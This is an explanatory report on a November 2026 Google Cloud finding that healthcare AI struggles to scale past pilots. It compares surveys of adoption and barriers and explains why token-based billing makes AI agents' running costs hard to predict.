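# Google Cloud's November 2026 report on why healthcare AI stalls after the pilot stage

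## What the report says and who is behind it

In November 2026 Google Cloud, the part of Google that rents out computing power and sells AI models to other organisations, published a report on AI in healthcare. Its main finding is that healthcare organisations still embrace AI but have trouble moving it from trials to organisation-wide use. Two reasons it gives are unpredictable costs and growing technical complexity, according to *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage* (Hughes, 2026), a 16 November article on the trade news site Healthcare Dive. Nearly 60% of the healthcare executives in Google's survey had faced "integration and deployment challenges", which roughly means trouble connecting AI tools to existing software and getting them into daily use.

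The report itself has not been found, so its title, the number of executives surveyed and their countries, the survey dates, the wording of the questions, and any figures behind the point about costs are unknown. The data may not be new, because Google has based a new publication on an old survey before. The healthcare edition of Google Cloud's *AI agent trends 2026* draws on answers that executives gave in 2025. Two other Google Cloud publications from 2026, *State of infrastructure in the agentic AI era* and *From tokenmaxxing to ROI*, cover similar topics. There is no evidence that the November report is an edition of either, and neither gives separate results for healthcare, so their figures cannot replace the missing ones.

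The 60% figure measures how common integration challenges are, not how often they end a project. A hospital that struggled for a year to connect an AI tool and then rolled it out to every ward would count, and so would a hospital that gave up. The figure also doesn't measure how many executives find AI costs unpredictable, although costs come first in Hughes's account. She credits the diagnosis to the report in the body of the article, while Healthcare Dive's summary line credits it to Aashima Gupta, Google Cloud's healthcare director. It is unclear how much of the diagnosis comes from survey answers and how much is Gupta's own reading.

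### Pilot, production and scaling

A pilot is a limited trial of an AI tool with few users, sites or patients, usually with its own budget and support. For example, a health system with ten hospitals and 2,000 doctors might try an ambient scribe, a tool that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. Thirty volunteers at one clinic would use it for three months, with an innovation fund paying for it and an engineer from the vendor on call.

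Suppose the volunteers like the scribe and the clinic keeps it. It is now in production, meaning that people use it routinely in real work, with a line in the permanent budget, support from a help desk that knows how it works, and monitoring by someone whose job includes checking the drafts for errors. But only thirty doctors have it. Scaling means moving a tool from a pilot to production across most of the organisation, which here means most of the 2,000.

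The terms "in production" and "at scale" often describe different achievements in AI, which explains some of the apparent conflict between Google's surveys. A tool can be in production at one clinic for years and never scale. Scaling is also harder, in ways that are difficult to foresee from a small deployment. With thirty doctors, an engineer can fix problems by hand, and the monthly bill is small enough that nobody minds if it doubles.

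### Aashima Gupta and the launch of Gemini for healthcare

Gupta is global director of healthcare strategy and solutions at Google Cloud, and she was complaining about pilots before the report came out. In March 2026, theCUBE (2026), a video programme about the technology business, interviewed her at HIMSS, a large annual conference on health technology, for a series on Google Cloud's partners. She joked that healthcare has a disease called "pilotitis": "There are too many pilots, not many that scale." She attributed this to operations, meaning how an organisation will scale a tool, with what rigour, and on what platform.

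She also advised organisations to start with a strategy that top management sponsors and to involve doctors and nurses from the beginning, because the tool will change how they work. She recommended setting up a team to attack the organisation's own models and find their weaknesses before others do. Her last piece of advice was to "think platform first", meaning that an organisation should choose a common technical base before it adds more tools. She went directly from there to Google's own platform, which includes its Gemini models, a catalogue of more than 200 other models and a security product called Model Armor.

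Not everyone on the programme thought healthcare was stuck. Nneka Emegwa of the consultancy Accenture, who appeared with Gupta in a second interview for theCUBE, described a dramatic leap from the previous year's pilots to real clinical and business applications. Baiju Jacob of TEKsystems, a services firm that builds on Google's technology, sat beside Gupta for the "pilotitis" remark and agreed that people were tired of experiments, which he called "so 2025". He added that boards now wanted to know what return their money had brought. These are sales conversations, and the speakers seem to be making two different pitches, one that the market has already moved and the other that it needs help to move. SiliconANGLE's *6 signals defining healthcare's agentic evolution* (2026), a round-up of 18 March from the same coverage, includes an interview in which a Google Cloud director and an executive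 of the consultancy Cognizant discuss a practical obstacle, the difficulty of integrating AI with older systems.

By November, Gupta had been describing the problem in public for at least eight months. In a company blog post of 5 March, *Helping healthcare move from data to agentic action* (2026), she wrote that the industry may merely have exchanged paper files for a mountain of data that is even harder to navigate. At Google Cloud's Next conference, she told a reporter that the question was now implementation rather than adoption, according to TechRadar's *Humans will do high-touch, empathetic, clinical judgment-type work* (2026).

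On 10 November, six days before the Healthcare Dive article, Google Cloud announced a product to address this problem. Gemini for healthcare is an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out several steps with software tools within limits that people set. It connects to an organisation's existing records and claims systems. According to *Google Cloud debuts Gemini for healthcare* (Hughes, 2026), it is aimed at both providers (hospitals, clinics and health systems) and payers (insurers and health plans). So far it is available only in preview, an early release to selected customers. *Google launches Gemini for healthcare* (Gioino, 2026) lists several large American customers, including the hospital groups Northwell Health and HCA Healthcare and the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts. Gupta told Gioino that "Humans are acting as an integration layer today", meaning that nurses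 and doctors spend much of their day carrying information from one system to another.

The report's diagnosis, that technical complexity holds AI back, closely matches the problem Google had launched a product to solve a few days earlier. Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud, opened the launch announcement, *Introducing Gemini for healthcare*, by describing how patient records, coverage policies and clinical evidence sit in disconnected systems. Healthcare organisations therefore need "a single, secure, governed orchestration layer", Kurian (2026) wrote, and he named the product in the next paragraph.

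None of this makes the finding false, since companies build products around problems their customers really have, and a firm that supplies computing to hospitals hears about failed projects early. The point about costs is a little awkward for Google, which sends some of the bills, but Google can also use it to promote its platform. In *From tokenmaxxing to ROI*, Oliver Parker, its vice-president for AI, writes that the choice of platform is key to total cost. The November report is best read as a vendor's account of its market. It is well informed, but likely to dwell on obstacles that Google can offer to remove more than on others that would be just as real, such as a shortage of nurses to test a tool.

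### Google's earlier surveys

Google Cloud has surveyed executives since 2024 about generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Four of these surveys are relevant here. The first covered healthcare and life sciences, including drug companies as well as hospitals. The web page *Gen AI and business performance. The results are in* presents its results. The second, *The ROI of AI in healthcare and life sciences* (2025), surveyed about twice as many people in the same sector. ROI is return on investment, the financial gain from a project relative to its cost. The other two, one on infrastructure and one on ROI, were published in 2026 and cover many industries.

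| Survey | People | Who they were | When they answered | Separate healthcare results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First healthcare survey | 305 | Senior leaders in healthcare and life sciences | 2024 | Combined with life sciences |
| Second healthcare survey | 605 | 390 leaders in healthcare, 215 in life sciences | April to June 2025, with extra life sciences answers in September | Yes, for some questions |
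| Infrastructure survey | 1,402 | Senior IT decision makers in 12 countries | Research complete in January 2026 | No |
| ROI survey | 2,403 | Senior executives across industries | Unknown | No |
| November 2026 report | Unknown | Healthcare executives | Unknown | Yes |

Google Cloud ran the 2025 survey with the research firm National Research Group. Respondents' organisations had to have more than 100 full-time employees and more than $10 million in annual revenue, a low threshold that a mid-sized clinic group could meet. The United States supplied 241 of the 605 respondents, about 40%, so the sample relevant to American hospitals is much smaller than the total. The rest came from Canada, Europe, Latin America, Asia and the Middle East. Everyone in the survey's table of job titles is a director or above, or the head of a department. A survey that the nonprofit Digital Medicine Society ran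 with Google for Health, another arm of the company, reached a very different group. The society's *3 Key Insights for the 2026 Health AI Horizon* (2025) reports 2,041 respondents in 90 countries, of whom 29% were clinicians and only 13% executives or administrators.

Google Cloud hired the consultancy GBK Collective for the infrastructure survey and set stricter conditions for taking part. Companies needed at least 1,000 employees, or 500 in Asia Pacific and Latin America. Respondents had to know generative AI, consider it important to their organisation's future, and either have it running or plan to within twelve months. Excluding sceptics is reasonable for learning what users of AI struggle with, but it means the survey cannot be used to estimate how many companies want AI.

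Its best-known number is a good lesson in how to read the others. Google reports that 83% of organisations need infrastructure upgrades to support AI agents in production, and Collins (2026), in *The gap between AI ambition and infrastructure reality is widening*, ran the figure on 9 July under a headline that 83% "must overhaul their infrastructure". The answers behind it are milder:

- 12% said that their systems needed fundamental upgrades.
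- 29% said that specific core systems needed major upgrades.
- 27% said that they needed only minor integration work and tuning.
- 16% said that they could support a first pilot with minimal effort.

Google got the 83% figure by counting everyone except the 17% who had full confidence in their systems. Only 41% need major rebuilding work, about half the headline figure. We can't tell whether Google calculated the November report's "nearly 60%" in a similar way without seeing the answer options.

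The wording of questions matters as much. The infrastructure survey asked respondents to name "the most significant hidden costs" they had met when scaling AI, which presupposes that there were some; 81% chose operational complexity and engineering overhead. The wording of the Google Cloud ROI survey instead favors a positive view of AI. Its headline result is that 86% of executives "agree that AI drives cost-efficient growth", but they were responding to a narrower statement, that AI had let them increase revenue or output without a proportional rise in operating costs. An executive whose company's operating costs rose by 9% while its output rose by 10% could agree. The same executives ranked better security, compliance or regulatory readiness first among the factors that had helped them move AI from pilot to production. Beneath the ranking, Google adds that unified platforms often meet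 such needs.

Within a single year, Google has published figures that make AI look reliably profitable and others that make it look hard to run, so people can cite its statistics to support either optimism or pessimism about AI. The figures don't contradict each other, because AI can be profitable where it works and very difficult to install elsewhere.

### From six months to "stuck"

The report contrasts most sharply with Google's first healthcare survey, from which Google reported in 2024 that 80% of healthcare and life sciences organisations took a generative AI idea into production within six months. Two years later, Google reports that healthcare struggles to get beyond pilots. Taken at face value, the two statements imply that either something went badly wrong in between or one of them is mistaken.

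The two findings are mostly compatible and can both be true of the same hospital at the same time. The 2024 figure is about a use case, which can be a single tool in one department. The imaginary health system with thirty doctors would count if the clinic had adopted the scribe within six months of someone suggesting it. The November finding is about adoption across the whole organisation.

The rest has to do with whom Google counted. Of the 305 leaders in the first survey, 62%, or about 190, had generative AI in production. The 2025 edition lists exactly 190 as the 2024 base for its question on the time from idea to production. If the 80% is a share of the same group, as seems very likely, it represents about 152 people, or half of everyone surveyed. The same correction applies to the claim on the Google Cloud web page that 74% saw a return on at least one use case. Google does state there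 that this is a share of executives with AI in production, and as a share of all 305 it is about 46%.

Another difficulty is that Google asked for the *average* time from idea to a use case in production, which excludes projects that never get there. An organisation that abandoned nineteen pilots and finished the twentieth in four months could honestly answer "four months" and be counted as fast.

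The 2025 survey has the same limit. According to a note in the publication, the figures include only those who use generative AI in production, unless Google indicates otherwise, so a hospital with forty pilots and nothing in routine use would not be counted. Coverage of the figures tends to omit this condition. PYMNTS's *Google Exec Sees New Era of Growth for AI and Healthcare*, which gives the release date as 16 October, reported that 44% of healthcare and life sciences executives had AI agents in production, without mentioning that everyone in the sample already had some generative AI in production. A companion article, PYMNTS's *Google Cloud Report Says Generative AI Is Delivering Real Returns In Healthcare*, described "a clear shift from experimentation to scaled deployment", but the sample could not show such a shift because Google had left out organisations that were still experimenting.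 In Google's wider survey across industries, the share with AI agents was 52%, and APMdigest noted that healthcare and life sciences lagged slightly.

The 2025 publication was less triumphant than its coverage. Google Cloud wrote that organisations were "now struggling to enhance the patient experience" with generative AI, and that value depended on moving past pilots into larger, connected deployments. The share reporting a better patient experience had fallen from 66% in 2024 to 61%, and the share reporting business growth from 58% to 52%. These declines may not be early signs of the November finding, because the 2024 figures come from only 190 people. Even if both samples had been random, chance could explain a gap of up to about eight points between the two years, which is larger than either decline.

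## How many healthcare organisations have moved past pilots

Surveys by organisations other than Google Cloud put the share of healthcare organisations that have adopted AI at from 2% to more than 90%. The figures differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Most American hospitals now use AI for something, but very few healthcare organisations in any country use it throughout their operations.

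### Four meanings of adoption

The loosest measure of adoption is whether individual staff use AI. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of 1,692 doctors used AI for at least one task in their practice. The association writes in its summary that over 80% of doctors use AI, but that figure, 81%, includes the 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered, and a chart labels it "any awareness or use". Even the 72% is little evidence of adoption by employers, because the most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care, which a doctor can do with a chatbot on a phone. The Digital Medicine Society got a similar result in its international survey with Google for Health, where 30% of clinicians reported not using AI at all.

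An organisation can also count as an adopter if it is running any AI project, including a pilot. In the consultancy Guidehouse's *2026 Healthcare AI Trends Report*, which analyses a survey by the health technology society HIMSS, 78% of leaders said their organisations were engaged in AI projects. Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025* covers interviews by KLAS, a research firm that surveys healthcare organisations about their software. Nearly every organisation KLAS interviewed in 2025 was piloting or using AI, but few had extended it across departments. KLAS's own *Healthcare AI Update 2025* reports that the share using AI rose from under half early in the year to more than two-thirds by the end, so presumably many of the rest were still piloting it.

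Other researchers counted organisations with at least one AI tool in production. The research firm Eliciting Insights found that 75% of American health systems used at least one AI application in 2026, up from 59% a year earlier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026). The firm's chief executive concluded that organisations "have moved beyond pilots", but using one application isn't enough to show that. UPMC Enterprises (2026), the investment arm of a large Pittsburgh health system, reported that over 90% of health systems had deployed AI from outside suppliers. McKinsey found a lower figure, 50%, partly because it asked only about generative AI and included payers, fewer than half of which had implemented it. McKinsey's figure rose from 25% in late 2023 to 47% in late 2024, then by only three points over the following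 year.

Far fewer organisations use AI across the whole enterprise. According to Deloitte's *2026 global health care outlook*, about 30% of large health systems ran generative AI at scale in selected areas, and 2% had deployed AI enterprise-wide. That 2% is three or four executives in a sample of 180. In KPMG's *Global tech report 2026*, 13% of healthcare organisations were putting AI into production at scale, with returns from several uses, 66% had some uses running and returning value, and 21% were mostly still testing. KPMG presents the 66%, up from 32% a year earlier, as evidence that AI is beginning to scale. It also reports that 76% expect to deploy AI at scale within twelve months, nearly six times the 13% already doing so.

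The imaginary health system with thirty scribe users would count as an adopter under all of these definitions except the last.

### What American hospitals report

The best evidence on hospitals comes from the American Hospital Association's yearly information technology survey, which is sent to hospital chief executives to complete or pass to whoever knows the subject best. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals, a response rate of 55%, and weighted them to correct for the kinds of hospital that were less likely to reply. They found that 81% of hospitals used AI in 2025. Generative AI was used by 77%, and predictive AI, which estimates such things as a patient's risk of falling, by 69%.

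The share of US hospitals using generative AI inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a provider keeps patients' charts, orders and notes, almost doubled in a year, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The 2024 figure comes from Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which also found that another 24.7% of hospitals planned to start using it within a year. The 2025 figure is therefore only a little above the 56% those plans implied. Richwine and colleagues describe the new 77% as more than double the 2024 rate and far above what hospitals had planned, but that comparison overstates the growth because the 77% is not limited to generative AI inside the EHR.

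For each type of AI, respondents could say that their hospital "currently uses" it, that it planned to, that it didn't plan to, or that they didn't know. There was no option for a pilot, so a respondent whose hospital had a trial in one clinic could truthfully choose "currently uses". Hospitals with any use of AI reported an average of 9.4 uses from a list of 16, which suggests that they have gone further than a single trial, although each use could still be small.

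*Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) reports an autumn 2024 survey of 43 American non-profit health systems, which asked what stage each had reached with 37 uses of AI. All 43 had at least started work on ambient scribes: 40% were developing or piloting them, 47% had deployed them in limited areas and 14% had deployed them fully. Adoption was therefore 100% if development and pilots count, 60% if only deployments count and 14% if only full deployments count. The 14% is probably out of date, because scribes have spread quickly since.

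| Survey | Who answered | When | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | 1,692 US doctors | January to February 2026 | Doctors using AI for at least one task | 72% |
| Digital Medicine Society, with Google for Health | Clinicians among 2,041 respondents in 90 countries | 2025 | Clinicians using any AI | 70% |
| Guidehouse, with HIMSS | 50 leaders of US providers | Summer 2025 | Any AI project | 78% |
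| KLAS | 3,370 people at 1,742 providers and payers | 2025 | Piloting or using AI | Nearly all |
| Richwine and colleagues | 2,203 US hospitals | April to October 2025 | Any current use | 81% |
| Eliciting Insights, in Fierce Healthcare | Executives of 120 US health systems | 2026 | At least one application | 75% |
| McKinsey | US leaders of providers, payers and healthcare technology firms | Late 2025 | Generative AI implemented | 50% |
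| KPMG | 128 executives worldwide, at organisations with revenue above $1 billion | Published May 2026 | AI in production at scale | 13% |
| Deloitte | 180 executives of large health systems in six countries | August to September 2025 | AI across the whole enterprise | 2% |

### How much a survey of 50 people can show

Guidehouse also found that 52% of the leaders it surveyed (26 of 50) felt operationally ready to deploy AI. If the 50 were a random sample, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48/50), or 14 percentage points. The true share could easily be anywhere from 38% to 66%, so we can't tell from the survey whether most providers are ready.

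The sample wasn't random either. It consisted of HIMSS members, who are probably more interested in technology than the average hospital manager, and the formula allows only for chance. The press release, Guidehouse's *Survey* (2026), omits all of this uncertainty, and its headline is "Nearly 50% of hospitals aren't ready to implement AI at scale". The headline also adds the words "at scale", whereas the 52% in the full report refers to being ready to deploy AI solutions.

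With 2,203 hospitals, the same formula gives a margin of about two points. Deloitte's sample is much smaller, and the formula is unreliable for percentages near zero, such as Deloitte's 2%. A method better suited to small percentages gives a range of roughly 1% to 6%, so organisation-wide use would be rare even at the top of that range.

### Which tools have spread

Ambient scribes are the most common use of AI in American hospitals, at 73% in the data that Richwine and colleagues analysed. Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, found a similar figure using data from Epic, the largest American EHR vendor, instead of a questionnaire. By June 2025, 62.6% of 2,784 hospitals using Epic's software belonged to a health system that had installed a scribe or was installing one. This figure includes partial rollouts, because they counted every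 hospital in a health system as an adopter once the system had started.

Predictive models inside health records are older and nearly as common. Richwine and colleagues found that 70% of hospitals used AI to predict risks for inpatients, such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 59% used it to identify high-risk outpatients. These models were also more widely used within organisations. In the survey by Poon and colleagues, 48% of health systems had fully deployed early detection of sepsis, more than three times the share for scribes. One likely reason is that a sepsis model can run in the background on every inpatient's record, while doctors adopt scribes individually.

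Stalled pilots can't be the whole problem if organisations are also lukewarm about tools they have deployed widely. Of the health systems working on risk prediction, 38% reported a high degree of success, compared with 53% for clinical documentation. The figure for diagnosis was 19%, even though 90% had deployed AI for medical imaging in at least some areas.

Many other uses of AI were still on trial when Poon and colleagues did their survey. They found that 71% of the health systems were developing or piloting AI to summarise inpatients' charts, and none had fully deployed it. For prior authorisation, the approval that a payer must give before certain treatments, 59% were developing or piloting AI and 15% had fully deployed it. A year later, Richwine and colleagues found that 30% of hospitals were using AI to generate prior authorisation requests and 33% were using it to summarise charts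 when nurses hand over patients. The questionnaire's wording makes it unclear how many of these were pilots.

AI agents are at an earlier stage, although estimates vary widely. McKinsey found that 19% of organisations had implemented agentic AI and another 51% were testing it in small proofs of concept. Of more than 3,000 KLAS respondents, 17 specifically mentioned agentic AI and one organisation reported using it. The true figure is probably between the two, because people asked about agents by name may count an ordinary chatbot, while people asked about AI in general may forget a small agent project. Google's 44% for agents is higher than either, but it covers only organisations already using generative AI.

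### Differences between hospitals and countries

After adjusting for other characteristics, Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals using Epic were 17 percentage points more likely to use AI than those using other electronic health record systems. Members of multi-hospital systems were 13 points more likely to use it than independent hospitals. Hospitals with about 400 beds or more were 10 to 11 points more likely to use it than those with fewer than 100, as were the most profitable fifth of hospitals compared with the rest.

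The unadjusted gaps were wider in 2024. Everson and colleagues found that 49% of hospitals on Epic had generative AI, compared with 16% of those on Oracle's EHR and 3% of those on CPSI/Evident. The share was 54% among major teaching hospitals and 26% among non-teaching hospitals. It was 25% among rural hospitals and 36% among urban ones.

Generative AI may be narrowing some of these gaps. Critical access hospitals, which are small, mostly rural and get special federal payments, were 8 percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI in 2025, but showed no clear difference in their use of generative AI. Richwine and colleagues suggest that AI scribes and similar tools depend less on well-structured data and that hospitals see them as lower risk.

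In 2024, only 6.5% of for-profit hospitals used generative AI inside their EHR, but 51% planned to within a year, the highest share of any ownership type. By 2025 they were about as likely as comparable government hospitals to use some AI, but those with AI reported about four fewer uses than the government hospitals did. Among hospitals on Epic, 29% of for-profits had an AI scribe by Yang and Graetz's measure, compared with 70% of non-profits.

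Surveys of executives tend to miss the hospitals that are furthest behind. KPMG and Deloitte surveyed only large organisations, but about half of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. If 2% or 13% of large organisations have scaled AI, the share of all hospitals that have done so is probably no higher.

There is less evidence from outside the United States. Deloitte found that about the same share of organisations were running generative AI at scale in selected areas in the United States as in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. In those five countries, 22% of executives expected AI to be a major focus in 2026, compared with 37% in the United States. KLAS studied 182 organisations in 43 countries outside the United States. According to Pennic (2026), in *KLAS Global HIT Trends 2026 Report*, AI was the top technology investment priority in every region,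 but 37% of organisations were still prioritising strategy, governance and readiness assessments. Many of these organisations had probably not started a pilot.

### Which obstacles come first

Google blames unpredictable costs and technical complexity for healthcare AI stalling after the pilot stage. Cost and complexity each rank first in at least one of the other surveys here, but none puts them together at the top. In the vendor Wolters Kluwer's *Defining AI's role in the care setting remains a key challenge*, doctors and nurses named the cost of implementation first. Both obstacles rank fairly high in *Healthcare professionals show high AI enthusiasm but limited knowledge*, a peer-reviewed survey.

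| Survey | Leading obstacles |
|---|---|
| McKinsey | Integration first, lack of internal capabilities third; 43% named risk and safety |
| Digital Medicine Society | Workflow integration 72%, unclear direction from leaders 68%, staff capacity and training 61% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Cost of implementation, quality and reliability, lack of trustworthy data |
| Guidehouse | Cybersecurity and privacy 48%, limited budget 48%, data quality 42%, lack of expertise or leadership 36% |
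| Poon and colleagues | Immature AI tools 77%, financial concerns 47%, regulatory uncertainty 40% |
| KPMG | Cybersecurity, unreliable data, regulation and compliance |
| KLAS, in Becker's Hospital Review | Lack of governance, uncertain returns, difficult integration |
| *Healthcare professionals show high AI enthusiasm but limited knowledge* | Leaders' lack of knowledge 62.8%, integration 57.4%, cost 54.1%, regulation 50.0% |

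The list of possible answers explains some of the disagreement. Poon and colleagues asked health systems to rank six barriers, and integration wasn't one of them. An information officer whose new tool wouldn't connect to the EHR might well have chosen "immature AI tools", which 77% put first or second. Guidehouse's figures cover only the use of AI to automate repetitive tasks and improve efficiency.

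"Integration" also has two meanings. For an engineer it usually means getting software systems to exchange data. In its survey, the Digital Medicine Society asked about workflow integration, which is closer to whether a tool fits into a nurse's or doctor's day, and presented the result under a heading that the barriers "aren't technical—they're human". One arm of Google co-sponsored that survey, while another stresses technical complexity. Google Cloud's phrase, "integration and deployment challenges", is broad enough to cover both meanings.

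Small changes in a survey question can move cost up or down the list of barriers. *Healthcare professionals show high AI enthusiasm but limited knowledge* asked the same respondents about barriers in the healthcare system generally and at their own institution. For the system generally, 43% named cost and 64% named regulation. For their own institution, 54% named cost and 50% named regulation.

Respondents' jobs have a large effect on which barriers they report. Half of the respondents to Poon and colleagues' survey were chief medical information officers or held similar posts, and only 7% of the health systems put lack of leadership support among their top two barriers. In the Digital Medicine Society's survey, where executives and administrators made up a small minority, 68% complained of unclear direction from leaders. Executives in that survey worried about guidelines and resources, while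 91% of the clinicians who used AI rated integration as moderately or very difficult. The Wolters Kluwer result suggests that clinicians care no less about cost than others do, even though they rarely pay the bill. When the AMA asked doctors what would help them adopt AI, 88% wanted a trusted body to validate a tool's safety and effectiveness, and 86% wanted assurances about data privacy.

Most sponsors found a problem they can help solve. Guidehouse lists a lack of internal expertise among the barriers and advises readers to bring in outside expertise. The Digital Medicine Society found a shortage of training and offers courses. KPMG concludes that healthcare lacks the right operating models and helps clients design them. These organisations could have reached such findings without distorting any answers, just by choosing which barriers to list and which results to stress. Academic surveys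 have their own slant. Poon and colleagues, several of whom work for health systems, mainly blamed the tools that vendors sell.

Independent surveys give reasonable support to Google's point about complexity, at least if complexity includes fitting AI into daily work. Its point about costs is harder to check, because "limited budget", "financial concerns" and "cost of implementation" all describe how much AI costs or how little money there is. A hospital can have these problems even when it knows exactly what a tool will cost.

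## Why the running costs of AI are hard to predict

A hospital that pays a fixed monthly fee for each doctor using an AI tool can work out next year's bill from the number of doctors. Companies that run AI models often charge instead by the amount of text processed, which depends on how difficult the cases are and how the software handles them. The unpredictable costs in Hughes's account of Google's report fit this second kind of billing better.

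### A fee per user or a bill by the token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words. The company running the model counts the tokens that go in (the request, the instructions and any documents sent along) and the tokens that come out, and sets a price for each. One call to a model, meaning one request and its answer, therefore costs:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

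OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives its customers the same formula, with a third, lower rate for input that the model has processed recently. Suppose a hospital asks a model to draft a letter requesting prior authorisation, using 20,000 tokens of extracts from the patient's chart, and the letter comes to 1,000 tokens. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the letter costs five cents, four for the input and one for the output.

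Inference means running a trained model to get an answer, as opposed to training it. The price can vary from one call to the next. In Google Cloud's price list, *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, the output price covers the model's reasoning as well as its response. A call therefore costs more when the model reasons at length about a messy chart than when it answers at once, even if the responses are equally long.

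Gonzales (2026), in *Google Targets AI Sticker Shock*, compared the two ways of paying for Gemini Enterprise, Google's package of AI assistants and agents for businesses. One is to buy seats, or licences for one user each, which start at $30 a month. The other is to pay by the token, for which he used the prices of Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. Those prices will double in January 2027.

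| Users | Assumed monthly use | Token charge, 2026 prices | Token charge, 2027 prices | Seat fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in a pilot | 25 million tokens in, 2.5 million out | $28 | $56 | $750 |
| 100 active users | 500 million in, 50 million out | $563 | $1,125 | $3,000 |
| 500 heavy users | 5 billion in, 500 million out | $5,625 | $11,250 | $15,000 |

Paying by the token looks cheaper in every row, although Gonzales left out the memory, computing and storage that Google may bill separately. Token charges are also much harder to extrapolate. From the first row to the last, the number of users and the seat fees rise 20-fold, but the token charge rises 200-fold because Gonzales assumed that a heavy user processes ten times as much text as someone in the pilot. If the pilot runs in 2026 and the rollout in 2027, the token charge rises 400-fold.

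Under a fixed fee, the seller bears the risk of heavy use, and the customer pays even for doctors who hardly ever log in. Token billing shifts that risk to the customer, who pays nothing for idle accounts. The seller's risk under a fixed fee is limited, though. Gemini Enterprise seats have usage quotas, and the customer decides whether work beyond them pauses or continues at token prices. A vendor that has underestimated use can also ask for a higher fee when the contract is up for renewal.

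If the imaginary health system from earlier paid a fixed fee per doctor for its scribe, going from 30 doctors to 2,000 would multiply its bill by about 67. That increase is steep, but anybody could have calculated it before the pilot began.

### How an agent's bill grows with each step

An AI agent calls a model many times during one job. The model doesn't retain the earlier calls, so the software commonly resends the instructions, the documents and whatever the agent has found and done so far. In its price list, Google warns users of its live voice and video service that it bills tokens from past turns again "in every new turn".

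Call the starting text c and the text added at each step g, both in tokens. The first step sends c, the second c + g, the third c + 2g, and so on. Over n steps the total is:

total input = n·c + g·n(n − 1)/2

The first part grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the second grows roughly with the square of that number. For example, an agent that prepares prior authorisation requests might have c = 20,000 tokens of chart extracts, payer rules and instructions, and g = 2,000.

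- In 5 steps it uses 100,000 + 20,000 = 120,000 input tokens.
- In 25 steps it uses 500,000 + 600,000 = 1,100,000 input tokens.

A case with five times as many steps costs about nine times as much. At an illustrative $2 per million input tokens, a short case costs $0.24 and a long one $2.20, so 100,000 cases cost $24,000 if they are all short and $220,000 if they are all long. Output adds less to the total. If the model writes 500 tokens at each step, at $10 per million, output adds $2,500 for the short cases or $12,500 for the long ones.

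The hospital can't choose how many steps a request takes. A request with a tidy chart and a clear rule might take five steps, while one with a missing scan and an ambiguous policy might take 25. Input for the 100,000 cases costs $33,800 if 5% of them take 25 steps and the rest take five, and $63,200 if 20% take 25. A pilot at one clinic with fairly simple patients could easily have 5% long cases, and the hospital's specialist departments 20%.

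A budget based on the average number of steps can still be too low. Suppose half the cases take 5 steps and half take 25, for an average of 15. A 15-step case uses 510,000 tokens, but the average across all cases is 610,000 because the long cases use disproportionately many tokens. A hospital that budgeted for 15 steps per case would set its budget 16% too low, even though it had the average number of steps right.

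The tools an agent uses also add text to its input. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in its price list, *Pricing*, that the definitions for its web browsing tool add about 6,600 input tokens to a request. An agent that files its paperwork through a payer's website would send those definitions at each step, adding about 165,000 tokens over 25 steps.

A single prompt can set off hundreds of further actions, according to the Google Cloud blog post *83% of organizations need to upgrade their infrastructure to support agentic AI* (Bradstock, 2026). If 200 were steps like the ones above, one run would use 43.8 million tokens and cost $87.60. Real runs should usually cost less, because many of the actions are database queries that don't call a model, and developers can have an agent summarise or drop earlier text. But if a hospital doesn't limit the number of steps, an occasional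 case could cost hundreds of times as much as a simple one.

### List prices in December 2026

The $2 price in the example is close to the middle of the market. The table shows standard prices per million tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud's price lists. The last column gives the input cost of 100,000 cases of 25 steps each at those prices.

| Model | Input | Output | Repeated input, from cache | Input for 100,000 long cases, without cache |
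|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 | $1,100,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.20 | $880,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 | $440,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 | $440,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | $3.00 | $15.00 | $0.15 | $330,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 | $220,000 |
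| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 | $220,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google), until 31 December | $0.75 | $3.75 | $0.075 | $82,500 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic), prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $11,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $11,000 |

The same work costs a hundred times as much at the top of the table as at the bottom. In practice the number of tokens would also differ, because models take different numbers of steps and can divide text differently.

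Customers also pay several smaller charges. All three companies charge 10% more on current models to keep processing in a particular region, which a hospital might want for patients' records. OpenAI and Anthropic charge $10 per 1,000 web searches. Google charges $14 per 1,000 after the first 5,000 a month, and one question can lead to several searches, each billed.

Jobs that can wait are cheaper. Anthropic takes 50% off both input and output for work submitted in batches, and OpenAI and Google offer similar discounts. A hospital could use them to summarise the next day's charts overnight. But Anthropic doesn't give the discount on its hosted agent service, even though the long agent runs there would benefit most from it.

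### Caching and smaller models

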